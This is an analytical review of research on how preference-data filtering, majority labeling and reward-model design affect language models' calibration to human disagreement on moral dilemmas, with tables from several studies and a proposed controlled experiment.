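*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) reports that most of 28 language models were close to undecided on MoralChoice's high-ambiguity scenarios, although a few showed clear preferences. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models, the newest from autumn 2025, on the same scenarios and got a very different result.

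They needed one action in each dilemma to count as the rule-breaking one, so they kept 544 of the 680 scenarios. In 42 of the scenarios they removed, the original annotators had not agreed on whether an action broke a rule, so even here some disagreement was lost before testing began. They built the final set of 302 from the 544 they kept. In one dilemma, killing a gang's leader is the only way to save a group of hostages.

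Each model answered each dilemma 60 times, ten times for each combination of three wordings and two orders of the options. The researchers also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Each person saw one of four versions of a dilemma, so only about 33 people judged each dilemma in its basic form.

People's answers were near-even on 12 of the 20 dilemmas, meaning that between 30% and 70% of the answers favored the rule-breaking action. The Claude 4.5 and GPT models' answers were near-even on at most 4.

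The next table compares some of the models with the human votes. "Same verdict" means the model and the people both favored breaking the rule, both opposed it, or were both within 10 points of an even split.

| Model | Average distance from human share | Log loss against human votes | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 25 points | 0.743 | 30% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 26 points | 0.762 | 45% |
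| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 32 points | 0.997 | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31 points | 1.664 | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33 points | 1.835 | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27 points | 2.801 | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37 points | 2.881 | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41 points | 3.435 | 45% |

If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, a model that answered every dilemma 50/50 would have a log loss of 0.693. All 22 models did worse than that. GPT-4o mini reached the right verdict most often, and its answers were on average about as close to the human share as Claude 3 Haiku's. But its log loss was nearly four times Haiku's, presumably because it was almost certain on some dilemmas where many people disagreed with it.

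The largest losses shouldn't be taken too literally, because their exact values must depend on how the researchers handled estimated probabilities of zero. If a model never picks an action in 60 attempts, its estimated probability of picking that action is zero, and any human vote for the action would make the loss infinite.

Some of the older models' good scores don't reflect good judgment either. When a model gave no valid answer to any of the repetitions of a question, the researchers entered 50%, and Llama 2 refused or failed to answer far more often than the others. It also agreed with people on only 30% of the dilemmas, so much of its apparent doubt may be noise. Claude 3 Haiku was near-even on half of the dilemmas but matched people's verdicts as often as Claude Haiku 4.5, which suggests that a model can be fairly undecided without being random.

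Sauter and Schirmer had switched off step-by-step reasoning, which many current models use by default. In a check with GPT-5.1 and the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, switching it on changed the average probability of the rule-breaking action in the basic dilemmas by less than 2 points. Rises and falls can cancel out in an average, so the share of near-even answers may still have changed.

A deeper difficulty is that the survey counts votes across people, while the model test counts repeated answers from one system. A single person asked 60 times would also be quite consistent. Participants in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues were consistent even on a comparison that divided the group. A decisive model therefore resembles one person with firm views, who isn't necessarily miscalibrated. But a model reaches far more people than one person does. If a million people in the daughter's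 position each ask a different friend about assisted dying, they hear a range of opinions, but if they all ask the same model, nearly all of them may hear answer A.

### Results by level of agreement

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) makes a larger comparison, using posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers had a language model rewrite the posts and kept those it no longer identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 each. They prompted each model being tested as many times as there were human judgments, then compared the models' share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share.

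The average difference was 25 points for the best GPT models, 28 for the Claude models, and 22 for a panel that mixed answers from several models. The models' judgments were close to people's when at least 90% of the commenters agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the difference rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel, and the models often gave a single verdict, usually "acceptable".

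Part of that rise follows mathematically from favoring the majority view. A model that always gives the majority verdict will be 5 points off when 95% of people agree and 45 points off when 55% do. On the most divided dilemmas, where consensus is below 60%, that strategy would miss by 40 to 50 points, while answering 50/50 would miss by no more than 10. The GPT models missed by 34 points, much closer to the result of always giving the majority verdict.

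Reddit commenters are not a random sample, and they can read one another's comments, so their votes aren't independent. The researchers also kept only the verdicts that clearly blamed or cleared the person who posted. They dropped verdicts that nobody was at fault, that everybody was, or that more information was needed. This is striking for a benchmark about moral disagreement, because those answers are the closest to a tie. They made up just 1.4% of verdicts, though, so restoring them would hardly change the averages.

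Other studies have found the same tendency with different material. Kazuhiro Takemoto gave language models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), larger models usually leaned the same way as people overall, but their preferences were almost deterministic, while people's were graded.

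In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), people and ten models compared profiles that combine several moral features. On one set of comparisons, people chose the models' favorite 91% of the time. On another, two people agreed only 49–58% of the time, which implies a split between 50/50 and about 70/30, yet all ten models ranked the same profile higher. This doesn't prove that each model was confident, because a ranking has to put one profile first even when the margin is tiny. But someone who asked several models for a second opinion would probably get the same answer from each.

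### Asking for a percentage

A model that always recommends A may still predict correctly that 40% of people would prefer B. Researchers can test this by asking the model how a group of people would vote. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared this method with the common one of asking for a single answer many times and counting the results. On items that had strongly divided annotators, the percentages models stated were closer to the human split than the counted ones in 98% of matched comparisons. Tests based on repeated answers, including those of Sauter and Schirmer and of Russo and colleagues, therefore probably understate how well models can predict disagreement.

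The percentages that models state are still not very accurate. Ni and colleagues used five datasets, including HelpSteer2, from which they selected 200 pairs with at least a third of the votes on the losing side. Answering "50%" every time would miss by at most 17 points on such pairs. The best language model missed by 18 points on average. Small models trained on human votes missed by only 9 to 11 points, but on a random sample of HelpSteer2 they were almost useless at predicting which pairs would divide people. They may simply have learned to answer close to 50%.

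The broadest test of this kind is *SimBench*, in which Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) asked 45 models to predict how groups of people answered questions from 20 surveys and experiments. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means doing no better than predicting that people chose every option equally often. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Models predicted stated opinions better than choices, including choices in moral dilemmas. More reasoning made little difference to the scores.

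The study also compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Where people largely agreed, tuning improved the models' predictions by up to 40 points. The gain was steadily smaller on questions where people disagreed more, and tuning made predictions worse on the most divided questions. When questions were grouped by level of disagreement, the correlation between disagreement and gain was −0.942, though grouping smooths out much of the variation between individual questions.

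Hu and colleagues used entropy to measure how divided the answers were. It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when every option is equally popular. The gain from tuning disappeared at around 0.8, which is a split of about 76 to 24 on a question with two options. The 60/40 vote on assisted dying is therefore well inside the range where tuning made predictions worse.

### Other causes of one-sided answers

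The fourth premise was that a model's overconfidence shows in the answers it gives after release. The results above support this premise. Recent models are more decisive on contested moral questions than populations are, and tuning makes their predictions worse where people are most divided. But none of these studies compared a model trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data, and several causes other than filtering could produce the same results.

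One is the training objective. A model that learns to continue text incurs a large loss if it gives almost no probability to something people write, so it learns to cover the range of views. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the answers with the highest scores, and Hu and colleagues argue that this pushes a model to concentrate on one of them. Their statistical analysis splits the effect of tuning into a gain of 6.5 points, probably from following instructions better, and a loss of 1.7 points from less varied predictions. DPO with a small β also concentrates a model on one answer, even when the data are unfiltered and record a 60/40 vote perfectly.

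Tuning also makes answers to non-moral questions less varied. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the open-weight model Qwen3-14B before and after tuning, using ten answers to each of 200 factual questions. The share of questions on which all ten answers were alike rose from 1% to 28.5%. The comparison groups answers by shared wording, so some of the increase could come from a more uniform style. It also can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the other tuning stages.

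Three of the models in Sauter and Schirmer's data started from the same pretrained version of Mistral 7B. Two had then learned only from example answers, and their log losses against human votes were 0.82 and 0.89. The third, Zephyr, had also gone through DPO on AI-labeled preference pairs, and its loss was 1.50. Preference training may well explain Zephyr's higher loss, but the three models also learned from different examples, and 20 dilemmas are too few to be sure.

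Majority labels may also cause overconfidence. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on combined labels was overconfident even though its training data still included the pairs annotators disagreed on. A developer who stopped filtering out such pairs but kept majority labels might see no improvement.

Training on problems with checkable answers could add to the effect. Ni and colleagues compared models trained this way, mostly on mathematics and code, with conventionally tuned models built on the same base. On the strongly divided items, the models trained on checkable answers predicted the split better in only 18% of matched comparisons. Asking the conventionally tuned models to reason step by step usually helped, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause. In a sample of 40 cases, the models trained on checkable answers mostly treated annotators as if they would all apply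 the guidelines the same way, while the conventionally tuned models took people's different backgrounds into account.

A model's near-certainty under one prompt doesn't mean it has a firm position, because its verdict can change with the prompt's format. In *The Fragility of Moral Judgment in Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never changed their verdict when the researchers repeated a prompt. But when the researchers changed the order of verdict and explanation or moved the instructions, verdicts matched only 67.6% of the time. Across three formats, one of them free-form, a model gave the same verdict on only 35.7% of dilemmas. Retelling a story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, with the changes concentrated in morally ambiguous cases. Sauter and Schirmer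 reduce this problem by using three wordings and two orders, but they can't remove it.

The test format also matters, because almost all these tests required a choice between fixed options, and real users' questions usually don't. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, replies without a clear verdict came mainly from the free-form prompt. A model that picks A 98% of the time on a fixed-choice test might tell the daughter that people disagree about assisted dying and explain why. Adding an option that lets models avoid choosing may not be enough, since they rarely took the coin-flip option in Dickerson and colleagues' kidney study.

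Finally, developers may deliberately make models follow rules on sensitive subjects. Sauter and Schirmer added vivid descriptions of suffering to some dilemmas. In the cases about assisted dying, people became more willing to break the rule, but most models' answers hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to safety training. If they are right, a developer could restore every dropped vote on assisted dying and still get the same answer from the model.

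## Experiments that keep or drop low-agreement comparisons

Filtering out contested pairs is one of several possible causes of one-sided answers, and researchers can't separate these causes by comparing finished models. To isolate the effect of filtering, they have to train copies of the same model on datasets that differ only in their treatment of contested pairs. Several experiments come close, but most measure accuracy, toxicity or win rates, not whether a model's probabilities match people's votes.

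### Summaries that people agreed or disagreed about

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran an early test on summaries of Reddit posts, using an existing dataset in which many annotators had voted on some of the comparisons. Two summaries of a question about a road trip got 11 votes each, while all 22 annotators chose the same summary of a post about dating a married man.

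The researchers built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from this dataset: the comparisons with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mix that followed the range of agreement in the full data, and a random selection. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 randomly chosen comparisons. The mixed set gave the best accuracy, and the low-agreement set was clearly the worst. An 11–11 split has no majority, so labeling either option the winner is arbitrary.

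The high-agreement set resembles the data an agreement filter keeps, so its comparison with the random set is the one relevant to filtering. Gooding and Mansoor also checked how well each reward model ranked news summaries that experts had rated. The table gives Kendall correlations, which are 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
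|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The random set did better than the high-agreement set on every quality except factual consistency. However, the gaps are only 0.06 to 0.12, and chance can produce larger differences than that. Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the random and mixed sets had a similar spread of agreement, yet in the same table the two sets' correlations for factual consistency were 0.69 and 0.35.

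They then used each reward model to train a small summarizer, and scored its output by word overlap with reference summaries. The mixed set again gave the best results and the low-agreement set the worst. The high-agreement set brought no improvement on two of the three overlap scores, even though its reward model had good accuracy. Gooding and Mansoor suspect that reward models learn superficial signs of quality from easy comparisons.

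This is decent evidence that filtering can do some harm even on an everyday task, but weak evidence about moral questions, because people can often settle their differences over summaries. The researchers who collected the dataset agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% after talking them over. Five annotators discussing assisted dying would probably not resolve their disagreements this way.

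### Majority labels and individual votes

Zhang and colleagues measured confidence directly. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with the majority's choice as the label and once with every annotator's vote as a separate training example. They recorded the probability each model gave to the answer it scored higher, on 500 new examples from each dataset. These are the averages for MultiPref.

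| Pairs in the test set | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every vote |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Annotators diverged | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Training on every vote made the model less confident, but by about the same amount whether annotators agreed or were divided. A probability of 0.66 is too high when four annotators split 2–2, and 0.67 is too low when nobody opposed the majority's choice.

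On average, though, training on every vote brought the model's confidence much closer to its accuracy. In 64.8% of cases, the model trained this way picked the answer that an individual annotator preferred, and its confidence was 0.66–0.67. The model trained on majority labels did so in 66.3% of cases, but its confidence was about 13 points higher. This is a rough check, since one average can hide large errors in both directions, but it supports the view that majority labels make a reward model overconfident. In HelpSteer2 the effect was smaller, and confidence on agreed pairs fell only from 0.75 to 0.72.

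Both models were less confident on ties. A Bradley–Terry model can represent a tie by giving the two responses similar scores, but it has no separate way to represent two opposed camps.

### Reward models that predict a spread

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict how much annotators disagree about an answer. One version gives each answer a normal distribution of rewards instead of a single score. Another, for HelpSteer2, predicts what share of annotators will give each of the five possible ratings.

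To compare the models, they used AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks pairs by how divisive it expects them to be. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair above a randomly chosen pair that isn't divided, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A pair counted as divided if annotators significantly preferred opposite answers. For ordinary reward models, a small gap between the two answers' scores counted as a prediction of division.

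| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Normal distribution of rewards | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Predicted share of each rating | – | 0.648 |

The best spread-predicting model scored 0.16 higher than the best Bradley–Terry model on each dataset. It was no less accurate on MultiPref and about 2 points less accurate on HelpSteer2. Two much larger public reward models also scored below 0.5 on MultiPref (0.494 and 0.400).

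The improvement is modest. Only about 11% of MultiPref pairs are divided, or roughly 55 in a test set of 500, so scores between about 0.42 and 0.58 are hard to distinguish from guessing. A score of 0.615 is above that range, but it still means that the model gets the order wrong almost four times in ten. The measure may also slightly understate Bradley–Terry's performance, because any agreed ties among the undivided pairs would have small score gaps and count as false alarms.

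Predicting a spread takes more than a list of winners. Suppose the reward difference between the two assisted-dying answers varies from person to person, following a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The share of people who prefer A is then

P(A preferred) = Φ(m / s)

where Φ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a value. A mean of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 1 gives 60%, and so does a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 4. People in the first population barely care which answer wins, while many in the second care a great deal. If the only data are choices between A and B, the two are indistinguishable.

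Zhang and colleagues could tell such populations apart because MultiPref's annotators also reported ties and the strength of their preferences. In their model, a difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, and one of at least 1.5 is a significant preference. Under these rules, the mild population would produce 37% ties and 15% significant preferences, and the polarized one would produce 10% and 72%. A developer who deletes the ties and records only the winner discards the information the model needs.

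*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses the same problem, which statisticians call non-identifiability. It gives each answer a coarse label, such as good, normal or bad, and uses these labels to fix the scale of the distribution. An existing reward model or a language model can supply the labels cheaply, though on a moral question they might just reflect that model's view.

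A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it describes two opposed camps poorly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lets the predicted distribution take other shapes. The paper found that when people disagreed in the repeated HelpSteer2 ratings, their scores often formed separate clusters rather than varying slightly around an average. The model's predicted distributions had more peaks where people disagreed more.

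All these results concern how to represent votes that a developer has kept. Zhang and colleagues trained both of their Bradley–Terry models on data that included the contested pairs, so the experiment can't show what deleting those pairs would do.

### Five treatments of the same ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did include deletion, and used more value-laden material. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated a model's responses to prompts about gender. Many of the prompts were hostile, including one that asked why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". Each person rated five responses on a five-point scale for toxicity and four other qualities, which gave 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses.

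The researchers then trained seven open-weight models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using DPO on five versions of the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. The last column below is calculated from the size of the dataset.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity | Labels available |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 | 5,475 |
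| Average the ratings | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| Take one person's rating | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | −0.039 | about 260 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity six times as much as requiring unanimity did. But the unanimity rule left only about 15% of responses, because ratings differed on the rest. The supplement confirms that this rule produced fewer examples. DPO compares pairs of responses, so if both responses in a pair needed unanimous ratings, even fewer examples would remain. The unanimity rule's weaker result may therefore come mostly from having too little data.

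Scores on a general-knowledge test fit this explanation. For at least four of the seven models, the version trained on unanimous ratings scored within half a point of the untrained version, as one would expect if training had hardly changed the model. Exceptions included Qwen3-14B, which lost 5.5 points.

The rule was also much stricter than most agreement filters. On a five-point scale, it dropped a response even if one person answered "agree" and another answered "strongly agree".

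Comparing averaging with majority rating is fairer, because both produce one label per response. Suppose two people disagree that a response is toxic and a third strongly agrees. The majority rating is "disagree", which ignores the third person's objection, while the average is "neutral", which gives it some influence. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.229 and majority rating by 0.158, which suggests that the minority's ratings contained useful information. However, the two methods may have produced different numbers of usable DPO pairs, since responses with equal ratings can't form a pair with a winner.

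Even a clear result would not show whether a model's confidence on moral questions is justified, because toxicity scores don't measure calibration. A model that politely tells every daughter to respect her father's choice would score near zero on toxicity while treating the question as settled.

### Sexism and hate speech

*RA-DPO* (2026), which trained language models to detect sexism, reports the experiment closest to a controlled test of filtering. Each item had six votes, so the level of agreement is known for every pair. Of the 5,536 pairs, 12% came from 3–3 splits, 26% from 4–2 splits, 30% from 5–1 splits and 33% from unanimous votes.

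Without the 3–3 splits, a Llama model scored 1.0 point lower and a Qwen model 0.4 points lower than with a random draw that kept them. Training GPT-4o on the 3–3 splits alone lowered its score to 0.653, from 0.724 with prompting. So contested pairs can be nearly useless by themselves but do no harm as part of a larger dataset.

When Qwen trained only on ambiguous pairs, its training loss was 0.693, or log 2, which is the loss of a model that gives each answer a 50% probability. That is a failure for a classifier meant to pick the better answer, but 50% is exactly the right prediction for a 3–3 vote.

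The study also tested a small budget of 554 pairs, where choosing the pairs that looked most reliable gave worse results than choosing at random. When the researchers instead chose reliable pairs within each level of agreement, keeping the mix of levels the same as in the full data, the Llama model recovered 4.0 points and matched random selection. The harm therefore evidently came from changing the mix. These comparisons measure how well a model detects sexism, but not whether its confidence reflects how the votes were split.

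*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) is mainly about confidence. It uses HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 social-media posts, each labeled hateful, offensive or normal by three people. When annotators split between "hateful" and "offensive", the words they highlighted as reasons overlapped about as much as when they gave the same label. This suggests that many of them read the posts in the same way and disagreed because they had different standards for what counts as hate, not because they read carelessly.

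The researchers trained three versions of BERT, an older and much smaller language model. The first learned from majority labels. The second learned from soft labels, which record the proportion of votes for each label, such as two thirds "hateful" and one third "offensive". The third learned to predict each annotator's label separately and then averaged the predictions.

| Training | Accuracy on posts split between hateful and offensive | Confidence when wrong on those posts |
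|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 59.5% | 0.710 |
| Soft labels | 60.5% | 0.648 |
| Each annotator separately | 55.3% | 0.495 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that none of these methods solves the problem, because accuracy on contested posts stayed low. That conclusion relies too heavily on accuracy, which counts the majority's label as correct on posts where a third of the annotators rejected it. Baan and colleagues found the same flaw in majority-based calibration.

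The fall in confidence is more informative, and it fits premise 3, that training data without disagreement leads a model to predict firmer preferences than people have. Soft labels lowered confidence without reducing accuracy. The larger fall in the last row is harder to interpret because that model averaged 106 sets of predictions, some learned from as few as 50 posts, and averaging many noisy predictions lowers confidence whether or not the annotators truly disagree. The researchers also note that they tested only one boundary in one dataset and no reward models. All three versions kept the contested posts, so this experiment also compares ways of labeling posts rather than testing the effect of deleting them.

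### Results in favor of filtering

In other experiments, dropping difficult or doubtful pairs improved the model. Djuhera and colleagues removed pairs in which a reward model scored the recorded loser higher, and DPO on the remaining pairs improved a Llama and a Qwen model on almost every benchmark. Many of the deleted labels were probably unreliable. In UltraFeedback, one of the datasets they filtered, GPT-4 had often given both answers the same score, and people agreed with its preferences only 59–68% of the time.

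*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) kept the half of the pairs that were easiest for a model to learn, and this beat all the alternatives on three standard benchmarks. Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% helped only slightly, so the difficult pairs were not simply mislabeled. Larger models did best with a larger share of difficult pairs, which suggests that the right amount of filtering depends on the model. But the paper measured difficulty by a model's loss on each pair, which can be high even when every annotator agrees.

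Two studies dropped comparisons based on raters' own signs of doubt. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) dropped MultiPref pairs that annotators had judged with low confidence. This slightly improved results on Arena-Hard and on a win rate corrected for length, but slightly lowered the uncorrected win rate. A footnote in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that leaving out ties made a reward model more accurate at predicting which of two hypotheses scientists rated higher. That test scores only the direction of a preference, so recognizing a tie can't improve a model's score.

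The benchmarks behind these results may favor decisive models, though developers still have good reason to take the results seriously. On Arena-Hard and similar tests, a language model judges which answer is better. Zhang and colleagues gave MultiPref pairs to a judge with Arena-Hard's instructions, and it chose a winner on 73.1% of the pairs that people agreed about and 73.8% of the pairs they disagreed about. When people disagreed about whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. But the judge didn't always penalize breadth. For ambiguous prompts, it gave answers that covered several interpretations an average score of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for clarifying questions.

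If a filter made a model more one-sided about assisted dying, such a benchmark would probably not show it. A few contested moral questions could hardly affect an average over hundreds of ordinary requests.

### The missing test

No published experiment appears to vary how developers filter preference pairs and then measure whether the resulting models match people's votes on moral questions. The studies above contain most of the parts of such an experiment, and their weaknesses show what a better design would need.

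The training data should come from one large pool of pairs, with several votes per pair and a tie option. In many of the pairs, the two responses should give moral advice that takes different sides. The researchers would then draw training sets of equal size, with one label per pair, so that no treatment does better just because it has more data, as may have happened in Ali and colleagues' study.

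| Training set | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Random pairs, one randomly chosen vote each | The baseline: less data, but no filter |
| Random pairs, majority label | The effect of majority labeling alone |
| Random pairs, with tied votes excluded | The effect of dropping ties |
| Pairs that pass an agreement filter | The full effect of the filter |
| Pairs that pass the filter, with moral pairs restored to their original share | Whether the filter does harm beyond making moral pairs rarer |

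Using one random vote per pair preserves the proportions of votes across many pairs. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, found that when they adjusted the confidence of trained classifiers, one vote per item worked as well as the full distribution of votes. The baseline would have to count a tie as half a win for each answer or use a tie-aware model. The choice affects the scores, so the researchers should try both.

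The test set should contain moral pairs that the researchers select before anyone votes on them, so that no filter can shape the set. It also needs non-moral pairs with a similar range of vote shares. If the filter made a model equally overconfident about recipes and assisted dying, the problem would be general. About 100 people should judge each pair. With 100 votes on an evenly split question, even a model that predicted the true share exactly would appear to be off by about 4 points on average because of sampling error. With about 33 votes, the number for each basic dilemma in Sauter and Schirmer's survey, it would appear to be off by about 7.

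Filtering out disagreement should make a reward model exaggerate the majority's preference. If annotators vote independently and the filter keeps only pairs with three matching votes, a reward model trained on those pairs should give the majority's answer a probability of 77% on a question that splits people 60/40, while the baseline model should give it about 60%. A much smaller difference would suggest that votes are correlated, or that reward models learn too little from individual pairs for the exaggeration to appear.

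The researchers should then check whether a simple correction removes the damage. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's score gaps by the same number, chosen to make its probabilities fit a separate set of labels. This could undo the effect of a filter that had widened every gap by the same factor, but the labels must be individual votes rather than majority labels. In a simulation by Tao and colleagues, two groups of items had unanimous labels and a third group had labels split 70/30. Fitting the temperature to majority labels reduced the usual calibration error from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error measured against individual votes from 6.26% to 9.64%. If a model were still overconfident after its temperature was fitted to individual votes, a developer couldn't repair the remaining harm with a single setting.

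Measuring the reward model would test premise 3. Testing premise 4, that the overconfidence shows in a deployed model's answers, requires training a language model on each dataset. Researchers should repeat the training several times and with several values of β, since a higher β can cancel a uniform exaggeration. Each model should answer the moral questions many times in its own words. Raters who don't know which dataset the model was trained on would record whether each answer recommends A, B or neither, and whether it mentions that people disagree. The researchers should also ask each model what percentage of people would choose A. If those percentages stayed accurate while the advice became one-sided, the filter would have left the model's knowledge of disagreement intact.

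The reward-model half of this test could begin with existing data. MultiPref has four votes per pair and a tie option, and *PLC-DPO* (2026) sorted MultiPref's 10,461 pairs into unanimous, divergent and mostly tied groups to evaluate other models. The moral test set would have to be new. Ali and colleagues paid participants about $6,000 for 5,475 readings of a response, or $1.10 each. At that rate, 100 votes on each of 300 moral pairs would cost about $66,000, because each vote requires reading two responses. It might cost less, since Ali and colleagues' participants answered five questions about every response.

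## Ways to keep ambiguous comparisons, and when dropping is right

Until somebody runs that experiment, developers have to decide with incomplete evidence how to handle ties and divided votes. They have good reasons to drop some, but most of those reasons don't apply to a pair like the one on assisted dying.

### Reasons to drop

Some labels are simply wrong. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored the resulting models' answers with a separate reward model. One of the best methods ran six public reward models on every pair and treated a label as suspect if more than half of them scored the recorded loser higher.

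| Dataset | Score with no cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the suspect pairs helped on all four datasets, but reversing their labels did worse than no cleaning on three. If the labels had been plain mistakes, reversing them would have corrected them and should have worked at least as well as removal, so many were probably close or contested calls. The study can't confirm this, because it assumes that every pair has a correct label and measures success with another reward model, which may favor the same kinds of responses as the six used for cleaning. The results are also erratic. Removing only the pairs whose labels all six models rejected, presumably the surest errors, lowered the PKU-SafeRLHF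 score to 3.27.

A developer should drop a vote as an error when there is evidence of a mistake other than the disagreement, such as a broken interface or a written reason that describes the answer the rater didn't choose.

Careless work leaves evidence. Eckman and colleagues describe "straightlining", where people keep choosing the option in the same position, and planted items that tell people which option to pick. Time spent on each screen can also reveal annotators who don't read. Like consistency screening on clear-cut pairs, these checks can justify dropping one annotator's votes on any subject, moral or not. They don't justify dropping the pair, because the other annotators' votes on it are still good.

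If a question has a checkable answer, a split vote isn't worth reproducing. When three of five annotators choose the wrong solution to an equation, the developer should check the solution and ignore the votes, because training on the 3–2 split would teach the model that the answer is open to dispute. Moral prompts can include such questions too. Whether assisted dying is legal in a particular place is a matter of fact, and a response that gets the law wrong should lose the comparison however annotators vote.

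*Who and What?* (2026) supports collecting many votes per item but acknowledges that research groups with little funding may be unable to afford it. Extra votes on the same item also aren't always the best use of a budget. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar result for binary comparisons, but adds that the best way to spend a budget depends on the goal.

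This is an argument for collecting few votes per pair and against agreement filters, which need several votes per pair and then discard many of them. If three annotators must agree unanimously, only 28% of the pairs on which annotators generally split 60/40 survive, so the developer pays for almost 11 votes per surviving pair.

A cheaper plan is to collect extra votes only on pairs that are likely to divide people. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more annotators to such items. If 640 of 10,000 pairs concern moral questions, one vote on every pair and four more on each moral pair comes to 12,560 votes, compared with 50,000 for five votes on every pair. The developer should choose the pairs for extra votes by reading the prompts. A rule that adds votes only when the first two annotators disagree would miss 52% of the pairs with a true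 60/40 split, because two annotators agree that often by chance.

### Better questions for annotators

The cheapest improvement is to split the tie button into separate options, so that developers can treat each kind of tie differently.

| Annotator's answer | What it means | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "Equally good" | She would be happy with either answer | Count half a win for each, or use a tie-aware loss |
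| "Can't compare" | Each answer is better in a way she can't weigh against the other | Mark the question as contested, but don't train on the pair as a tie |
| "Don't know" | She lacks the information to judge | Ask someone who has it |

The buttons will help only if annotators understand them the same way. Eckman and colleagues report that survey respondents rarely click on links to definitions, so the explanation should be on the button itself. They also describe "motivated misreporting", in which people learn to avoid answers that lead to more questions. If choosing "can't compare" opens a follow-up question about why, annotators may soon stop choosing it.

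One solution is to ask exactly one further question after every answer. Annotators who pick a winner would say how strongly they prefer it, and those who don't would say which way they lean, if at all. Asking about leanings would have been useful in the kidney survey, where many people who chose the coin evidently leaned toward one patient. The developer would then have both a tie and a forced choice from the same person. The drawbacks are that the task would take longer and some annotators might invent leanings.

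A scale for how strongly raters prefer an answer should have separate options for "negligibly better" and "unsure", which Llama 2's lowest rating combined. It also helps to have raters score each answer on its own. According to Xu and colleagues, raters choosing between two answers tend to favor the more assertive one, and reward models trained on several kinds of feedback can outperform those trained on one. On a moral question, a bias toward assertive answers could do harm even if the developer kept every vote.

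Showing some pairs twice to the same annotator reveals how much of a split comes from people who would change their answer. If a tenth of the pairs are repeated, the number of votes rises by 10%. Showing pairs in random order requires no extra votes and prevents the same sequence from pushing every annotator in the same direction, though one pair can still influence the next.

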